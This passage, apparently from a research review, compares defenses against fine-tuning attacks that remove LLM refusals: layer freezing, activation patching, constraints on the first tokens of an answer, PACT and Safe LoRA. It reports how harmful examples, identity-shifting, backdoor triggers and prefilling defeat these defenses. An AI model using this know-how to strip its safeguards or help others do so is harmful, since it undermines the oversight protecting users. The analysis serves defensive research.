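Li and colleagues also tested freezing other layers, so their evidence is stronger than the evidence for neuron freezing. After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3 with layers 13–31 frozen, the harmful rate was 37.31%, even though this froze 19 layers and SPPFT froze only seven. Freezing layers 0–5 gave 59.42%, worse than freezing nothing. On the other three models, freezing all the layers on one side of the band gave harmful rates of 13.65% to 35.12%, compared with 2.88% to 7.12% for SPPFT. Slower learning cannot easily explain this difference, so the position of the frozen layers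 seems to matter on ordinary data.

An independent test found a smaller benefit. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) tested freezing layers while training Llama-2-7b-chat to handle images as well as text. Freezing layers 6–14 lowered the attack success rate from 58.6% to 41.3% on text requests and from 97.3% to 91.5% on requests with images. Freezing the layers before or after these raised both rates slightly compared with no freezing. Layers 6–14 were again the best ones to freeze, but the model still complied with many harmful requests.

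In an appendix, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples with harmful ones added. Lee and colleagues overlook these runs when they say the original evaluation used only backdoor and ordinary data. The table gives harmful rates after training.

| Harmful examples added | Llama-2, full | Llama-2, SPPFT | Phi-3, full | Phi-3, SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
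| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

SPPFT always did better than full fine-tuning, but it had lost much of its protection by 200 examples. These runs used learning rates 30 to 60 times lower than those in the main tests on the same two models, which probably limited the damage. Li and colleagues did not try freezing other layers in these runs, so it is unclear from them whether it still mattered which layers were frozen once the data were harmful.

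They intended SPPFT for easier conditions than these. For a fine-tuning service, they assume that a moderation filter removes openly harmful examples and that the customer does not know which layers are frozen. For open models, they offer it to honest users who want the model to keep refusing harmful requests. A provider that relies on both a filter and SPPFT still needs to know what happens when harmful examples get past the filter.

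### Patching an attacked model

Lee and colleagues attacked six models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-DPO (which share a base model), the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B, and Yi-1.5-9B. They trained LoRA adapters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, using three random seeds per setting. After training on 100 examples, the explicit refusal rate on AdvBench fell from above 0.9 to 0.06 or less for every model. They counted a refusal only if the original model also assigned the text a reasonably high probability, which excludes most gibberish, and separately used Llama Guard to classify whether answers were unsafe.

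Lee and colleagues then used activation patching to find the layers at which they could restore refusal. They ran the original and attacked models on the same text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the attacked model's hidden state (the vectors that represent the text at that point) with the original model's. The attacked model's remaining layers then finished the computation. The researchers patched the whole prompt and then each new token of the response. If the attacked model refuses, its remaining layers can still turn an undamaged hidden state into a refusal, even though the attack changed those layers too.

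After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 restored almost no refusal (rates of 0.00 to 0.05). The rates rose to 0.77 to 0.91 at layer 15 and 0.90 to 0.93 at layer 18. Patching the last layer gives the ceiling, because the whole hidden state then comes from the original model. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which patching restores at least half of the ceiling. This was layer 15 for all three seeds. They initially tested only every third layer on models of this size, so the estimate could be off by a few layers.

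Inserting a foreign hidden state might cause refusal just by disrupting the model. To check, Lee and colleagues patched in states that the original model had computed for a harmless prompt, and refusal never rose above 0.10. States from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusal in the middle layers, so the recovery depended on what the hidden state represented.

### Freezing up to the transition depth

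These results suggest that a provider could defend a model by freezing every layer up to the transition depth. If the attacked model's upper layers refuse whenever they receive an undamaged hidden state, this should preserve refusals by ensuring that they always receive one. Lee and colleagues tried this by freezing layers 0–17 of Llama-3.1-8B and similarly chosen blocks of the other models. A separate set of runs had put Llama's average transition depth at layer 17, so the frozen block covered both estimates. They then repeated the attack with 100 examples on the remaining layers. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of each model.

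The columns headed "unsafe" give the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe. Ranges cover the three seeds.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before | Refusal after, with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, with freeze | Unsafe, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
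| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

Explicit refusal disappeared on all six models. Lee and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but the attacker hardly needs to know which layers are frozen, because once a provider freezes some layers, ordinary training optimizes the others.

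Unlike this test, SPPFT uses full fine-tuning and freezes an interior band of layers. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test with full fine-tuning on the four models that Li and colleagues had studied. They used the published bands and 100 harmful examples, and as a control, they froze an equally wide band higher in the model.

| Model | Frozen band | Refusal before | No freeze | Published band | Matched control |
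|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.05–0.14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.04–0.15 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.00–0.03 |

On Gemma, freezing the published band worked slightly better than freezing nothing, but even there the control did better on one of the three seeds. On Llama-2, the control preserved more refusal than the published band. There was no clear evidence on any of the four models that freezing the safety layers worked better than freezing other layers, unlike in the original results on ordinary data.

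Li and colleagues had reported a much lower harmful rate, near 25%, in their runs with 100 harmful examples. But they mixed those examples with 1,000 ordinary ones and used a low learning rate, while Lee and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone. Both sets of results are consistent with a defense that weakens as the harmful training signal grows.

### Where the damage moves

Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the models they had attacked with frozen layers. Such a model is identical to the original up to the last frozen layer, so patching at or below that layer changes nothing. If the attack has removed refusal, the transition depth must therefore lie above the frozen layers. It did in all six models, but this follows from the attack's success, so how far the transition depth moved is more informative.

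On Llama, freezing layers 0–5 left the transition at layer 15, and freezing layers 0–11 left it there or moved it to layer 18, depending on the seed. Freezing layers 0–17, which include layer 15, moved it much further, to layer 27 or 28. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 then restored almost nothing, so the training had not simply damaged the first layer it was allowed to change. The transition moved less on the other five models. It was two to four layers above the frozen block on four of them and four to nine layers above it on Qwen.

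Lee and colleagues also patched in the other direction, with a consistent result. They took hidden states from the Llama model they had attacked with layers 0–17 frozen and inserted them into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this reduced refusal from at least 0.93 to zero. States from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal between 0.70 and 0.85 at the same layers, so most of the effect came from the harmful training.

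Freezing more layers reduced the total size of the weight update, eventually to 0.55 times its size without freezing. But the average change in each matrix that could still train grew to 1.57 times its size without freezing, so the remaining layers partly made up for the frozen ones.

Fine-tuning only a few layers was enough to weaken refusal. When Lee and colleagues trained only the bottom four layers on 100 harmful examples, refusal fell to between 0.00 and 0.32 on all six models, and Llama Guard rated 50% to 95% of the answers unsafe. This is a problem for SPPFT because each of its published bands leaves at least the bottom six layers trainable. Moving the band down to cover the bottom layers does not solve the problem, since training only the top four layers removed most refusal on five of the six models.

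### What the freeze still protects

With fewer harmful examples, freezing the layers up to the transition depth protected some models. After fine-tuning on five examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 5% of harmful requests without a freeze, 91% to 96% with layers 0–17 frozen, and 16% to 24% with the matched control. The freeze still protected the model at ten examples, but that protection had collapsed by 25. It lasted longer on OLMo-2-7B, which at 25 examples still refused 95% to 98% of harmful requests with the freeze, compared with 30% to 50% with the control.

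Freezing the safety layers partly preserved refusal on Tulu and Qwen. After 25 examples, refusal with the freeze was 0.21 to 0.52 on Tulu and 0.33 to 0.60 on Qwen. On Yi, refusal after ten examples was 0.85 to 0.93 with the freeze and 0.80 to 0.87 with the control, so the location of the frozen layers may have mattered little. The freeze's effect on OLMo-2-13B could not be measured at five or ten examples because the unrestricted attack also failed.

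Harmful examples are more likely to reach a provider by accident as part of a larger dataset. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Llama on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. With 5% harmful data, refusal was 0.74 to 0.92 with the freeze, at most 0.10 without it, and at most 0.06 with the matched control. The model still learned most of what it would have learned about the task without the freeze. Refusal with the freeze fell to between 0.08 and 0.14 at 15% harmful data, and to at most 0.04 at 35%. A customer who chooses the data can therefore defeat the freeze by including a larger share of harmful examples.

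These results are hard to turn into a safe limit on harmful examples. In Lee and colleagues' dataset, 5% was only five harmful examples, and 15 were enough to break the defense. Li and colleagues' 5% setting had 50 harmful examples, yet SPPFT kept the harmful rate near 8% on both models. The two studies used different models, frozen layers and training settings, so neither the number nor the percentage of harmful examples is enough to predict whether freezing layers will protect a model. A provider would have to measure the limit for its own model and settings.

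Freezing layers outside the safety layers can also protect a model against an attack that uses only a few examples. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten "identity shifting" examples, which train the model to adopt an obedient persona. The model then complied with 99.80% of harmful requests. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.61%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.15%. All six layers are below the band of safety layers that Li and colleagues published for this model. In Li and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning did more damage with these six layers frozen than with none frozen. The best layers to freeze may depend on the training data.

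The freeze also had a benefit that refusal rates don't measure. At 100 examples, Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe with the freeze than without it on all six models, and the matched control showed little of this benefit. On OLMo-2-13B the unsafe share fell from about 0.9 to between 0.23 and 0.63. The improvement was smallest on Llama-3.1-8B, where about 90% of answers were still rated unsafe. Lee and colleagues found that 30% of answers with the freeze, and 7% without it, contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe. Two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning, and a typical one repeated the request and then called it illegal. A refusal rate near zero therefore overstates how badly the freeze failed.

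Freezing all but the last layer kept the two OLMo models refusing most harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate was 0.66 to 0.73 on the 7B model and 0.90 to 0.96 on the 13B model, where Llama Guard rated no answers unsafe. With the last two layers trainable, the rates were 0.33 to 0.50 and 0.71 to 0.78. On the other four models, both freezes left refusal at 0.13 or less. Qwen was one of these, but its answers were almost never unsafe, so it had not become very useful to an attacker. Lee and colleagues do not explain why the OLMo models differ. Allowing only one layer to train would also limit what a provider's honest customers can teach the model.

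### Restoring refusal and defending it

Patching and freezing test different claims. If L is the original model's layers up to the boundary and U is the layers above it, the model's response to a request x is U(L(x)). The unrestricted attack changes both parts, to L′ and U′.

| Situation | Computation | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | U(L(x)) | Refuses |
| After the unrestricted attack | U′(L′(x)) | Complies |
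| Attacked model with a patch | U′(L(x)) | Refuses |
| After an attack with L frozen | V(L(x)) | Complies |

The patch shows that one set of upper layers, U′, still refuses when it receives the original hidden state. Training could also change the lower layers when it produced U′, so the upper layers did not have to remove refusal by themselves. As with frozen neurons, the freeze works only if training cannot find *any* upper layers V that comply when they receive L(x). Patching tests only U′, so the only way to find out whether the freeze works is to freeze the layers and attack again.

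Li and colleagues' method leaves a similar gap. It looks for layers where harmful and ordinary requests become distinguishable, but an attack can succeed without removing that distinction. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original models' hidden states and applied it unchanged to the attacked models. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. After the models were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the AUROC was still between 0.750 and 0.995. The attacked models had mostly kept the information that a request was harmful but had stopped refusing such requests.

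Some of that information probably comes from before safety training. In three base models, newly trained classifiers scored 0.907 to 0.944, almost as high as the 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned versions. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached about 0.84, so vocabulary accounts for part of this. Li and colleagues found no gap between the two kinds of request in base models, but they measured average angles, which can miss a difference along only a few directions. If base models already represent the distinction, much of what safety training adds is the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. Fine-tuning can still break that connection in later layers when the layers that recognize harm are frozen.

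The signal from the frozen layers also has to last until the end of the network. Lee and colleagues could eliminate refusal in the original models they examined by removing the refusal direction in the final layer alone. Fine-tuning could therefore cancel refusal in any trainable layer above the frozen ones, even if the frozen layers produce a perfect signal.

Earlier research on factual knowledge reached a similar conclusion. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, identifies layers that carry a fact while a model answers a question. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that these layers do not predict where an edit will best change the fact, and suggests that an edit in one layer can override information in another. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case where optimized edits at random locations changed behavior as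 effectively as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behavior. This also weakens the evidence from scaling a band of layers or copying it into another model, unless researchers compare the result with equally well-optimized changes elsewhere.

The frozen models lost refusal because training changed the weights that were still free, which requires no built-in backup. Self-repair, by contrast, happens while a model is running, with no change to its weights. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer in a language model and found that another compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such compensation reflects an opposition between components that already exists in the intact model.

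## Holding the first output tokens in place

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a model's answers, whereas freezing neurons or layers limits which weights can change. Three attacks succeeded 79.5% to 90.9% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 10.9% of the time with this method. The method protected much less in a 2026 test by other researchers, who used newer models and many more training steps.

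### How deep refusal goes

Aligned models tend to open their refusals in the same few ways. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To test how much such an opening does by itself, Qi and colleagues wrote the first words of base models' answers for them, a technique called prefilling. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a prefill, 16.4% after "I cannot" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making that opening likely.

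To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, they compared aligned and base models one token at a time. Both models read the same harmful instruction and the same harmful answer, which came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its refusal. At each position t, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

D(t) = Σᵥ p_aligned(v) · log [ p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) ]

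The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones. Several words into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to the base model's. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

They attribute it to the training data. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so once these reliably open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings to penalize.

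Earlier work found a similar decline in divergence outside safety settings, so the curve is not specific to safety. Prefilling the aligned model's answer is a more direct test. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never produced harmful content without a prefill, but did so 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. With 40 tokens, the rate was still only 57.0%, so the model kept some of its protection well past the opening.

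### What fine-tuning changes first

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss at each token position. The aligned model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the loss on the first tokens is high. For example, a token with probability 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2, while one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. The first few positions also had the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

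Ordinary data also produced the largest gradients at the start of the answer. Aligned models often begin a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas examples in task datasets usually go straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that unlearning the polite opening also disturbs the refusal opening. When they trained on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, attack success reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

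Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning damages more than the opening of a response. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) gave attacked models the beginning of a refusal that the aligned model had written. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the normalized rate of unsafe completions stayed around 50%, whereas a base model rarely gives a harmful answer after a few words of refusal. Restoring an attacked model's first tokens may therefore not be enough to make it safe, although preventing them from changing could still work. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Qi and colleagues add that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability.

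### A separate constraint for each position

Let p be the probability that the model being trained gives a token of the target answer, let p* be the probability that the original aligned model gives it, and let r = p / p*. Qi and colleagues replace the usual loss, −log p, at position t with

(2/βₜ) · log(1 + r^(−βₜ))

where βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at that position. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

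w = 2 / (1 + r^βₜ)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so r = 1 and w = 1, and the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As training makes the target token more probable, r rises and w shrinks, and w shrinks faster when βₜ is large.

In the experiments, βₜ was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose the aligned model gives a compliant token a probability of 0.001 after a harmful request. The table shows how much of the ordinary gradient remains as training makes that token more probable.

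| Probability of the token | Ratio r | Weight at β = 2 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Once the token is ten times as probable as before, learning has almost stopped at β = 2 but continues at nearly full speed at β = 0.1.

The weight w is always positive, so the loss slows the move toward compliance but never reverses it, unlike a penalty that pulls the model's parameters back to their old values. Once r is large, w is roughly 2/r^β. If nothing else changed, each further tenfold rise in r would take about 100 times as much training at β = 2, but only about three times as much at β = 0.5. Longer training should therefore weaken the first token's protection most.

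If fine-tuning does make the first token compliant, the next four may offer less protection than expected from their β. The loss compares them with what the aligned model would write after the same compliant opening. If alignment is shallow, the aligned model is already fairly likely to continue such an answer, so staying close to that model does not rule out compliance.

The start of training is another weak point, because the constraint has no effect until r moves away from 1, and six steps of ordinary fine-tuning were enough to remove refusal. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warm-up that raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

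### Results on attacks and ordinary tasks

They tested the method against three kinds of attack: training on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers; identity shifting, which trains an obedient persona; and a backdoor, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a trigger phrase. They scored the answers as in the 2023 study, counting only those with the worst rating as successful attacks. Each figure is an average of three runs.

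| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, no trigger | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

Before training, both models scored below 2% in every row. These attacks were short. The first two made 25 passes over 100 examples in batches of 64, or at most 50 steps, and the first ten of those steps were warm-up in the constrained runs.

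Qi and colleagues also trained both models on three ordinary tasks. The task scores in the table measure word overlap with a reference answer for the first two tasks and accuracy for mathematics.

| Task | Llama attack success, ordinary → constrained | Llama task score, ordinary → constrained | Gemma task score, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 | 51.5 → 51.9 |
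| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 | 99.2 → 98.6 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 | 63.3 → 63.6 |

The largest shortfall was in mathematics, where Llama started at 25.5 and gained about a quarter less than it would have from ordinary training. Gemma's attack success stayed below 3% with either method, so training on these tasks did little to weaken its safety.

Most of the improvement on ordinary data comes from the warm-up, which these tables include only in the constrained runs. When Qi and colleagues added the warm-up to ordinary training, the attack success rate against Llama fell to 3.8% on summaries and 3.3% on database queries, almost as low as with the constraint and warm-up together. With the constraint but no warm-up, it was 23.1% on summaries. A provider worried only about accidental damage on tasks like these could get nearly the same benefit by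 raising the learning rate gradually.

The constraint clearly mattered against attacks. After training on harmful examples, attack success was 89.4% with the warm-up alone, 29.1% with the constraint alone and 4.6% with both. The corresponding rates for identity shifting were 44.8%, 69.6% and 8.1%. With the backdoor trigger, the constraint alone did as well as the two together.

Qi and colleagues also tried the same β at every position on Llama. Attack success on harmful examples was 86.2% with β = 0.1 and 0.5% with β = 2, but at β = 2 the mathematics score fell to 2.1. A uniform β of 0.5 came closer to the position-dependent version, with 7.2% attack success and a mathematics score of 34.8. Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens gave a better balance between safety and learning than these uniform settings. They did not try putting the strong constraint on five later tokens,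 which would be a more closely matched control.

### Who has to apply the constraint

Only a provider that runs the training can enforce this objective, since anyone who holds the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead. The provider needs the aligned model's probabilities for the customer's target answers, and can compute them once before training.

For open weights, the corresponding defense is to train the model before release to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. This worked well against prefilling, where attack success with five harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. It helped much less against ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attack success was 55.2%, compared with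 88.9% for the original model. After fine-tuning that planted a backdoor, attack success with the trigger was 80.0%, compared with 90.9% for the original.

### Longer training and newer models

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with the constrained objective. They trained LoRA adapters on 4,500 ordinary and 500 harmful examples for about 7,500 steps (three passes in batches of two). The table gives the share of answers to questions from two public collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

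| Model and task | HarmBench, ordinary | HarmBench, constrained | StrongREJECT, ordinary | StrongREJECT, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 94.5% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, movie-review sentiment | 95.0% | 45.5% | 92.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 83.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 77.0% | 34.5% | 63.3% | 13.1% |
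| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 86.0% | 42.5% | 89.5% | 26.5% |

The constraint always helped, but it left at least a third of answers on HarmBench unsafe, and it did little for Llama-3.1-8B on either set of questions. It also kept Qwen from improving at mathematics. Qwen's accuracy was 56.6% before training, 81.7% after ordinary training, and 56.0% after training with the constraint.

Wang and colleagues found weaker protection even though their models trained on fewer harmful answers than those in the original harmful-examples attack (1,500 versus 2,500, counting repeats). They trained for 150 times as many steps, which fits the expectation that longer training gradually weakens the constraint, but the models, the use of LoRA, the judge and the test questions also differed. When a competing paper runs a method as a baseline, the results also depend on how carefully its settings were tuned,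 and this method is sensitive to both β and the warm-up.

Wang and colleagues' own method, PACT, constrains particular tokens instead of positions. They selected 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "but", that the aligned model gives much higher probability than the base model does when answering harmful requests. PACT penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of these tokens throughout the answer. On Qwen, it reduced the share of unsafe answers on HarmBench to between 13.5% and 29.5%, depending on the task.

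Its largest gain came from changing the aligned model's input. A harmful training example can weaken the aligned model's tendency to refuse, making the model a poor reference. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in predictions that the aligned model made from the partial answer without the request. This cut the unsafe share on the news task from 51.5% to 10.5%. Qi and colleagues' objective uses the aligned model's predictions on the full training example, so it may have the same problem.

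The constraint may also be less reliable when the harmful part of a training example comes later in the answer, because later tokens are only weakly constrained. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, which studies examples that mix harmful and ordinary content. Their alternative compares the aligned model with a deliberately misaligned copy and suppresses learning on any token, at any position, to which the copy assigns a much higher probability.

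Qi and colleagues warned that future adaptive attacks might defeat their methods. A search found no attacks designed to defeat the constrained objective, so its resistance to a customer who knows how it works remains untested.

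## Safe LoRA: projecting the finished adapter

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) let training run as usual and correct the adapter afterwards, whereas freezing weights or layers, penalizing changes, and constraining the first tokens all restrict training while it runs. They compare the adapter with the changes that turned the base model into the aligned model, and alter the parts that least resemble those changes. In their tests, this undid most of the damage from 100 harmful examples on two Llama models. Tests by others found smaller and less reliable gains, and a 2026 experiment suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the update smaller.

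### From two models to a projection

Safe LoRA needs the weights of the aligned model and its base model, but no data and no further training. For each weight matrix that has an adapter, it first computes the alignment matrix

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The unaligned weights usually come from the base model, so V includes all the changes that turned that model into a chatbot, such as learning to follow instructions. This makes V at best a rough guide to safety. Researchers also dispute whether weights contain a separate safety subspace at all. Hsu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the base model with a model that had lost its refusal through harmful fine-tuning.

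The next step is to build a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of an update lying in certain directions and discards the rest. The exact projector onto the output directions of V is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The inverse makes this slow, at about 2.2 seconds per matrix. Hsu and colleagues therefore use a substitute that takes less than a hundredth of a second:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

Here ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which measures the overall size of a matrix.

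Safe LoRA then measures how much C would change the direction of the update ΔW:

cosine = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F · ‖CΔW‖_F)

The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A cosine of 1 means that C leaves the direction of ΔW unchanged. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW; otherwise it keeps ΔW. Because ΔW = ABᵀ, Safe LoRA can do this by replacing A with CA, which keeps the adapter's form.

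Hsu and colleagues put adapters on two attention matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, which gives 64 updates to check. They call each update a "layer".

### Turning the update or shrinking it

The exact projector and its substitute can behave very differently. Consider an invented example, which is not from the paper, with

V = [[0.2, 0], [0, 0.1]] and ΔW = [[1, 0], [1, 0]]

This V has an inverse, so Ĉ simplifies to the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. For the substitute, VVᵀ has 0.04 and 0.01 on its diagonal and ‖V‖_F = √0.05 ≈ 0.224, so

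C ≈ [[0.179, 0], [0, 0.045]] and CΔW ≈ [[0.179, 0], [0.045, 0]]

The two nonzero entries of ΔW were equal, and now one is four times the other. The direction has changed moderately, with a cosine of 0.86. The size has changed far more, falling from 1.41 to 0.18, about 13% of the original.

| Operator | Cosine | Size of the update afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact projector Ĉ | 1.00 | 100% |
| Substitute C | 0.86 | 13% |
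| Substitute C, with V ten times as large | 0.86 | 130% |
| VVᵀ divided by the square of V's largest singular value | 0.86 | 73% |

The singular values of V are the factors by which it stretches its main directions, and the largest here is 0.2. The substitute favors the main directions of V because it multiplies each direction by an amount that grows with how strongly alignment training used it. But it also multiplies the whole update by a factor that depends on the scale of V, which has no obvious connection to safety.

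This raises a problem for Hsu and colleagues' explanation of Safe LoRA as a projection onto a safety-related subspace, because a projection removes something only if the subspace leaves some directions out. Alignment training usually changes all of a model's weights, so a square V probably has an inverse, as in the example, and the exact projector should then do nothing. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that after training on harmful examples, Llama-2's harmfulness score was 1.18 with the exact projector, 1.055 with the substitute and 4.66 with neither. This is possible only if some of the alignment matrices had no inverse, or if the computed inverse was inaccurate, which can easily happen when some singular values are tiny. They do not say which of these was the case.

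One could test whether direction or size matters by multiplying the original update by 0.13, which leaves its direction unchanged, and checking whether refusal returns just as well. Hsu and colleagues did not run this matched control.

### The original tests

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on three kinds of data: 100 harmful examples alone, 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the same 100 harmful examples, and about 50,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. For the summary data, the utility score is word overlap with a reference summary. For the other data, it is GPT-4's rating of general answers from 1 to 10. Each entry in the table gives the score before training, after ordinary LoRA, and after Safe LoRA.

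| Model and training data | Harmfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful examples | 1.06 → 4.66 → 1.06 | 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful examples | 1.10 → 4.64 → 1.10 | 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries and harmful examples | 1.06 → 2.63 → 1.30 | 34.0% → 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries and harmful examples | 1.10 → 1.65 → 1.27 | 28.7% → 49.4% → 49.0% |
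| Gemma, summaries and harmful examples | 1.03 → 3.80 → 2.21 | 32.4% → 50.0% → 46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 1.06 → 2.25 → 1.09 | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 |

For the adapters trained only on harmful examples, Safe LoRA applied C to all 64 updates. Both harmfulness and utility then returned almost exactly to their original values, as one would expect if C had removed nearly the whole update. A provider could get the same result by discarding the adapter. When the same correction was applied after full fine-tuning, the harmfulness score fell from 4.71 to 1.05 and the utility score again ended close to the original.

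The Alpaca result has a similar weakness. Training on Alpaca lowered Llama-2's utility score, so any method that moves the model back toward its original weights would likely improve both utility and safety. Hsu and colleagues left Llama-3 out of this test because its attack success rate rose by only about 3% at a suitable learning rate.

The summarization test is more informative, because the correction could also remove a useful skill the model learned in fine-tuning. With τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA replaced 7 of Llama-2's 64 updates, or about 11%. It had to replace about 35% of Llama-3's updates, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker alignment. Both models still summarized nearly as well as they had before the correction. Llama-2's attack success rate, measured by searching for refusal phrases, fell from 45.5% to 8.8%. Gemma did worse, with an attack success rate of 32.4%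 after the correction and a lower summary score.

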